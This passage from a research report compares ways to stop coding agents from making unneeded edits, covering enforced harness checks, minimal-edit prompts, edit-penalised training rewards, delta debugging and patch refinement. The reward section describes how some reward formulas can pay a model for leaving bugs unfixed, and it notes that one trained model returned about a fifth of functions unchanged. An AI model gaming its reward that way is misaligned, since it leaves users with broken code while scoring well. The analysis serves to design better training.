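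Chance also played a part. Qwen's total fell from 80 solved tasks to 41, so it must have solved about 21 tasks that it had failed when it had both tools. GPT-5-mini lost 54 tasks and gained about 28.

### Finding the fault first, then checking every patch

A stricter form of read-validate-write makes the agent gather evidence about the fault before it may edit at all. The repair system that Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, built has four stages:

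1. The system runs a test that reproduces the bug and saves the failure log.
2. The agent uses the log and the structure of the code to pick three suspect pieces of code. It has up to 36 tool calls for this.
3. The agent writes a patch for those pieces, with up to 20 tool calls. The system rejects any patch that doesn't apply cleanly or compile.
4. The system reruns the failing test, and runs the full test suite only if that test now passes. After repeated failures, it sends the agent back to choose new suspects.

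In the parse_date example, the log would point to parse_date, and the suspected locations would probably not include the unrelated helper in format.py. The system therefore limits where the agent edits and also makes it read the code before editing.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a limit of 56 calls, EviACT solved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.6% for Mini-SWE-Agent and 48.8% for Agentless. The gap between EviACT and Mini-SWE-Agent was wider on 100 recent issues from SWE-bench Live, where EviACT solved 44% and Mini-SWE-Agent 25%. With Claude Opus 5.5, EviACT solved 82.6% of Verified.

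Meng and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Version | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None of the three guardrails | 68.3% |
| Guided search for suspects only | 70.3% |
| Compile check only | 75.5% |
| Failing-test check only | 75.2% |
| All three, enforced | 81.0% |
| All three, as advice only | 72.7% |

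Guided search put the right file among the top three candidates in 71% of tasks, up from 46%, but on its own it added only two points, not much more than the variation between runs. Without guided search, the agent often still found the right file, but later and at greater cost. The two checks on the finished edit added about seven points each, so on these tasks checking the patch helped more than guided search.

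Search probably matters more in the full system, where the failure log from the test stage guided it and the right file ranked in the top three in 94.6% of tasks. How much search contributed to the final result is unknown, because no version used the other two guardrails without it.

EviACT's comparison of enforced and advisory checks is the best evidence here that a harness should refuse edits instead of warning about them. The agent saw the same suspects, compiler errors and test results in both versions, but in the advisory version it could proceed regardless. Enforcement had a large effect, adding 8.3 points (95% confidence interval: 5.7 to 11.1) and lowering the cost per task from about 3 cents to 1 cent. A read-before-write check may not do as well, because it can refuse a correct edit, whereas EviACT's refusals are based on evidence that a patch is broken or aimed at the wrong place.

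The option to return to stage 2 also matters when designing a limit on scope. About 15% of the Lite tasks returned to that stage, and roughly a quarter of those then succeeded, which added about 3.6 points. The fixed regions in Claim Plane had no such option, and they ended half the runs.

Meng and colleagues allotted 36 calls for finding and 20 for patching, reasoning that more patching can't help an agent that is looking in the wrong place. They did not test any other split. The full system used only 26.3 calls per task on average, so most runs probably did not come near the total limit.

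Lite also suits this design because it includes only issues that can be fixed in one file, in at most three places. Three suspects would often be too few for a feature that spreads across a project. Meng and colleagues also did not count unneeded edits, although their prompt asked for minimal patches. Across four benchmarks, they inspected 100 patches that had passed all the tests and judged 78 correct. Another 12 passed without properly fixing the bug, and the rest were unclear.

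### Reading the same code twice

More reading isn't always better. In the 1,200 runs that Hu and colleagues studied, agents reread code in 64% to 92% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. These rereads made up 5% to 11% of the cost of a task. Hu and colleagues counted a read as repeated if it returned at least five non-empty lines and an earlier read had returned them all.

The causes of repeated reads differed between harnesses. In Claude Code, half of them happened because a helper agent had explored the code and passed back only a summary, so the main agent had to read the same lines itself. Mini-SWE-Agent has no helper agents, but it edits through shell commands that may fail silently. Its agents reread code just before or after a patch 274 to 374 times over 300 tasks, compared with 56 times in Claude Code, whose edit tool shows the updated code.

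A read check doesn't have to increase repeated reading. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated reads took 5.0% of the cost in Claude Code, which had a check, and 8.4% in Mini-SWE-Agent, probably because Claude Code gives better feedback. Some of the repeated reads were also worth their cost. When a shell edit prints no output, looking at the file is the obvious way to find out whether anything changed.

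Hu and colleagues gave the agents CodeGraph, a structured search tool that looks up pieces of code and the links between them. It reduced repeated reading in some set-ups but not others, and raised the total cost by up to 28%. The length of its replies was part of the problem. These results are a reason for caution about the savings in CODESTRUCT, which came from a different tool and mostly different models.

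Written guidance worked better. Hu and colleagues' seven rules cut costs in most set-ups and rarely lowered the resolve rate. But the rules also covered repeated scripts and tests, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from changes in reading.

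## Instructions, training and pruning compared with caps and checks

Asking a model to keep the existing code is the easiest way to get smaller edits, and it also slightly raised the pass rate on short functions. Training can make a model produce smaller edits by default, and pruning can remove unneeded code after the agent has finished. Researchers have tested all three more directly than file caps or read checks. But the evidence for instructions and training comes mostly from tests on single functions, and pruning sometimes breaks a working patch.

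### Asking for smaller edits

In their study of planted bugs, Zhu and colleagues also ran all 50 model settings with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. That clause lowered the average excess edit distance by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.05). This gain is plausible because a model that rewrites a nearly correct function has more chances to introduce a new error.

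Models that over-edited heavily usually improved the most. GPT-5 with reasoning on cut its excess editing from 0.44 to 0.23, and its pass rate rose from 71.3% to 78.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. With the clause, DeepSeek R1 also made smaller edits, but its pass rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B. These included a stated budget of three lines and an instruction to locate the bug before fixing it, which are small versions of the two remedies.

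| Instruction | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line budget produced the smallest edits, and the model still passed about as often as with no instruction. The pass rates differ by at most nine of the 400 tasks, so their order could easily be due to chance. The budget was unusually safe because every planted bug could be fixed in one or two lines. In a real project, the person who sets the limit doesn't know in advance how many lines a fix will need.

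### Why other studies look less encouraging

In the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, some models still over-edited a lot when the prompt asked for minimal edits, with a precision of 45% or less. The researchers measured the effect of that request by telling the models to debug freely on 500 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. The request therefore had a large effect, though some of the drop may have come from the new prompt encouraging bigger changes.

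Results from the same benchmark suggest that an instruction may help less once a model works in a loop. On another sample of 500 programs, the researchers gave models up to three attempts, with the tests and error messages after each one. Pass rates rose, but precision stayed the same or fell for most models. Claude Code had the highest precision of the agents, at only about 50%. Models seem to have responded to failed tests by rewriting more of the program.

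The most discouraging result concerns whole repositories. Luo and colleagues grouped repair systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by whether their prompts asked for small patches explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Systems with an explicit request made 209% more total changes than the developers, those with only implicit guidance made 50% more, and those with no request made 191% more.

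This result is weak evidence that instructions fail in repositories, because it compares products that also differ in their models and harnesses. A team may well have added the request to preserve existing code because its agent over-edited. The counts also include tests and leftover scripts, and the request gives an agent no reason to leave out a new test file. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an association.

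Some models do handle these instructions badly, however. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes to buggy programs in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, added the phrase "with the minimal change" to prompts for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open-weight model. It fixed more of the real Java bugs in the benchmark Defects4J, 8.3% compared with 5.8%, but its average edit grew slightly, from 143 to 149 characters. (Each average covers only the bugs that version fixed, and the additional ones may have needed larger edits.)

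An instruction is easy to try, and for current models on short functions it probably does not lower the success rate. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of the same instruction with agents in whole repositories. Goel and colleagues planned one but never ran it. They predicted that the instruction would reduce unneeded edits from fix steps by at least 20% and barely affect those from debug steps.

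### Pricing edit size in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest way to add a soft budget is to charge for edit size:

Reward = success − λ × edit size

Success is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, edit size is the share of the code changed, and λ is the weight of the penalty on edit size. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and changes a share e of the code, its expected reward is p − λe.

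Suppose a model can return the buggy function unchanged, try a small fix, or rewrite half of it. The last three columns show the average reward under three edit penalties.

| Choice | Chance of success | Code changed | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Small fix | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | **0.30** | −0.10 |
| Broad rewrite | 60% | 50% | **0.60** | 0.10 | −1.90 |

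With no penalty (λ = 0), training favours the rewrite. It favours the small fix at λ = 1 and doing nothing at λ = 5. An attempt scores higher than doing nothing only if λ is below p ÷ e, which is 4 for the small fix. Harder bugs have a lower p, so as λ rises the model would stop attempting those first.

The model that Zhong and colleagues trained to make smaller edits may have learned a mild version of this. It returned about 20% of functions unchanged, and part of its reward was for code that builds, which unchanged code usually does.

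Zhu and colleagues made failure more expensive than a minimal fix:

Reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the tests pass

Reward = −0.2, if they fail

Because the researchers knew the smallest fix, they could penalize only the editing in excess of it. A minimal fix earns a reward of 0.1, and returning the buggy code earns −0.2. The formula still has a flaw, since a passing repair with an excess of 0.35 earns −0.25, less than a failed one. A model that can fix a bug only by rewriting the function would earn a higher reward by leaving it broken. This doesn't seem to have caused much harm in practice. On kinds of bugs absent from the training data, the model trained with this formula passed 78.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a model rewarded only for passing.

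### How PRepair keeps failure from paying

Ke and colleagues charge only correct repairs, and keep the charge so small that any correct repair earns more than any failure:

Reward = 1 − β × P, if the repair is correct

Reward = 0, if it is incorrect

P lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the edit's size relative to the model's other correct repairs of the same bug. An edit of average size has a P of 0.5, and one a standard deviation larger has a P of 0.73. With β at 0.05, as in the main Python experiment, their rewards are 0.975 and 0.963. This small difference still affects training because the method compares attempts at the same bug with one another. Returning the buggy code always gets a reward of 0.

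PRepair also applies the penalty to a bug only when the model's share of correct attempts at it reaches a threshold, which was 80% in that experiment. Until then, the model learns only to pass the tests. The calculation needs no reference fix, so in principle it could work on real tasks where nobody knows the smallest fix.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repair counts as small if it changes no more lines than the reference fix.

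| Training | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only correctness made the model solve more tasks but over-edit much more. This may be one reason coding agents over-edit, if companies train them mainly on whether tests pass. PRepair reversed the increase in over-editing without losing correct repairs. With a smaller model, its rate of correct repairs was 1.5 points lower than with correctness-only training in Python and 4.7 points higher in Verilog.

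The penalty weight β had to stay low, because raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the share of correct Python repairs from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share that were both correct and small also fell. The threshold seems less important, since applying the penalty from the start still gave 90.7% correct repairs. The Verilog result probably overstates how well the method works, because the training and test programs came from the same collection and models inserted the bugs in both.

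### How PAFT teaches a model to copy

PAFT uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, so it has no reward to price. Yang and colleagues lined up 1,535 buggy programs with their corrected versions and marked the tokens in each correction that also appeared in the buggy code. Training then minimised a weighted average of the model's errors:

Loss = Σ wₜ × (−log pₜ) ÷ Σ wₜ

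Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the right token at position t. The weight wₜ is 2 for a token to copy and 1 for any other token, which doubles the penalty for failing to copy. Every example still contains a correction, so returning the buggy program unchanged never matches the answer.

In one Defects4J bug, a loop stops altogether when it should skip a single option, because it uses `break` instead of `continue`. After ordinary fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed this but added an unnecessary check for empty values. With PAFT, it changed only the one word.

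Across Defects4J, PAFT raised that model's pass rate from 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.1%, and reduced its average edit from 94 characters to 81. The heavier weight accounts for only part of the gain in pass rate, because PAFT also trains on the text of the prompt and presents small corrections before large ones. With those two changes but equal weights, the model passed 8.3% of the time and its edits averaged 111 characters.

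Too strong a preference for copying made the results worse here too. With a weight of 4, the pass rate fell to 8.2% and the average edit rose to 107 characters. Yang and colleagues think the model then focused too little on the tokens it had to change. They tested small models that received one Java file at a time.

### Why reinforcement learning generalised better

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B on 14 kinds of planted bugs, then tested it on 20 other kinds. They also tested its general coding ability, and the untrained model scored 32.6%.

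| Training method | Pass rate, same kinds | Pass rate, new kinds | Excess edit distance, new kinds | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on exact reversals of the bugs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference between small and large repairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

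The model trained on exact reversals learned to undo 14 particular mistakes, and it lost half of its repair ability when the mistakes changed. Its edits on new bugs were tiny, but that measurement includes only the repairs that still passed.

The collapse probably came from the answers the model studied, since supervised training alone didn't cause it. A version given supervised training on the model's own passing repairs passed 78.0% of the time on new kinds of bugs. Mechanical reversals contain a pattern the model can memorise, while its own repairs stay close to how it already writes code. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it scores their size directly and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. This is probably why the model trained that way made smaller edits and kept its general ability.

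Reinforcement learning's extra attempts don't explain its advantage. It used 16 attempts per program, while the other methods that needed generated repairs used eight, but when cut to eight it still had a pass rate of 76.3% and an excess of only 0.030.

The trained models also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs in Defects4J. Qwen3-4B's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The tendency to make smaller edits therefore carried over to another language, but with so few successful repairs, this result is weak evidence about models that solve most of their tasks.

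None of these experiments trained an agent to work through a repository. Goel and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing unneeded blocks from recorded agent sessions before training on those sessions. This would address unneeded code that agents write as part of the fix.

### Delta debugging

The classic way to prune a finished patch is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002. It removes large groups of changes first and tries smaller groups when that fails.

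The parse_date patch from the start of the report has four blocks: a type check, a log line, the fix and a renamed variable.

1. Remove the type check and the log line together. The tests pass, so both stay out.
2. Remove the fix. The tests fail, so restore it.
3. Remove the renamed variable. The tests pass, so it stays out.

The method isolates the fix in three test runs, while testing the blocks one at a time would have taken four. The saving grows when a large patch contains long stretches of unneeded code. The method stops when removing any single remaining block makes the tests fail, so its result is 1-minimal.

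The method also keeps one of two guards that do the same job, because each removal stays in effect while the next block is tested. If each block were undone and tested separately, neither guard would be kept.

Delta debugging will still delete wanted code that no test covers. The hidden tests that decide a benchmark score would make a good check, but an agent working on a real project doesn't have them.

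### Pruning without the hidden tests

Goel and colleagues took patches that had solved their SWE-bench Verified tasks and tried several clean-up methods that would work in ordinary use. They judged the removed blocks by their stricter check, which takes the developer's version into account. In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

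| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's tests first pass | 3,031 | n/a | n/a | 97.3% |
| Ask the agent to justify each block | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Prune with the agent's own tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Prune with its tests and the project's | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early removed little code, raising the average share of needed code only from 0.700 to 0.710. It also lost the 2.7% of patches that the agent had not finished when its tests first passed.

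In the self-audit, the models had to justify every block of their finished patches, and the researchers removed the blocks they couldn't justify. This removed 1,238 of 13,729 code blocks. About 810 of those were unneeded, and roughly 1,480 other unneeded blocks stayed in. The models showed some judgment, dropping 40.5% of the unneeded blocks that made the program behave differently from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of the blocks that the tests had missed and the developer's version supported.

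Test-based pruning undid each block in turn and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed. It found nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of those mistakes involved behaviour that neither set of tests covered. The method also applied to only 37% of patches, because in the others the agent's tests didn't pass reliably or the agent had left no test command that could run on its own.

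Test-based pruning seems to break many working patches for the number of unneeded blocks it removes. Pruning with both sets of tests removed about 400 unneeded blocks. If the 89.1% applies to all 2,495 patches, pruning also broke about 270 of them, or two working patches for every three unneeded blocks removed. The self-audit had a much better ratio, removing about 810 unneeded blocks and breaking at most 115 patches. A team could reject a proposed removal if tests fail, but passing tests alone are a poor reason to delete code.

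Better tests from the agent would make pruning safer. Adding the project's tests to the agent's own raised both precision and the share of patches that survived. This is another reason not to count test files towards a modification budget, since an agent that writes fewer tests leaves fewer for a later pruning step to use.

### Rewriting the finished patch

Removing blocks can't shorten a needed block that is too long. RECAP, the refinement step built by Luo and colleagues, has a second model rewrite the whole patch. In one case, RECAP replaced an agent's four almost identical `if` blocks, which handled four connection settings, with a loop that behaved the same way.

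RECAP gives the second model, Qwen3.5 27B, the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch. Luo and colleagues trained this refiner on 5,540 examples. Most came from short developer patches that another model had padded with needless helpers, repeated checks and other unnecessary code. The refiner first learned to reproduce the short versions, then trained on pairs that contrasted a short patch with a longer one.

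Four repair systems were each run with RECAP attached on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The middle columns show the effect of refining every patch, and the last column shows the effect of keeping a new patch only if it passed the tests.

| System | Solved without RECAP | Solved, every patch refined | Working patches broken | Failed patches repaired | Solved, with test check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
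| Agentless | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 | 280 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 | 375 |
| Moatless | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 | 378 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 | 382 |

Refining every patch cut average total changes from 242% above the developers' to 4% above. It broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, or about 7%, but repaired 121 that had failed, so the number of working patches stayed fairly steady despite the damage. Luo and colleagues attribute the repairs to removing edits that had stopped a patch from passing. Some repairs may instead have come from a second model trying the problem again, especially for Agentless, whose patches were already close to the developers' in size.

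The results with the test check overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use. RECAP seems to have used the benchmark's own tests, because it broke no working patches. With those tests, any method that proposes changes and falls back to the original when they fail cannot lower the score. In ordinary use, the check would have to rely on the tests that led to mistakes in Goel and colleagues' pruning. When a language model instead decided which patches were safe to refine, the method performed about as well as when it refined them all.

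Without training, the same model lost 42 to 50 solved tasks on three of the four systems, though it gained six on Agentless. Trained only on the examples of short patches, it lost 60 to 74 on the same three systems, because it had learned to shorten patches but not when to stop. Training on the contrasting pairs corrected this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general model that received only a prompt, lost 29 to 44 tasks on each system.

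RECAP may also delete tests that users would want, a loss the resolve rate would not measure. Most of the short patches in its training data were SWE-bench fixes stored without their tests. The refined patches are almost the same size on average as those fixes, so they probably include few of the tests the agent wrote.

### The five approaches side by side

Instructions and training influence the agent while it writes its fix, which is when it adds most of the unneeded code. Pruning removes unneeded code afterwards. None of the figures below come from a study that directly compared all five methods on the same tasks.

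| Approach | When it acts | Excess it can reach | Measured effect on success | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | While the model plans and writes | Any edit the model recognises as unnecessary | +2.3 points on short functions | A controlled trial with agents in repositories |
| Edit-aware training | Before anyone uses the model | Habits in writing fixes | −1.5 to +4.7 points for PRepair, compared with correctness-only training on short programs | Strong models working as agents in repositories |
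| Modification budget, as a hard cap | At each edit or at submission | Extra files or lines, depending on the unit | Unknown for files; an enforced token cap cost 20 points | The same agent with and without a file cap |
| Read-before-write check | Before an edit to an existing file | Edits based on unread or outdated code | Unknown, because every trial also changed other tools | Turning off only the refusal |
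| Pruning or refinement | After the agent finishes | Unneeded code in the patch, but not wasted steps | 98.2% of patches survived self-audit and 89.1% survived test-based pruning; RECAP changed the total by −4 to +24 tasks out of 500 | Whether reviewers agree with the removals, and how many useful tests RECAP deletes |
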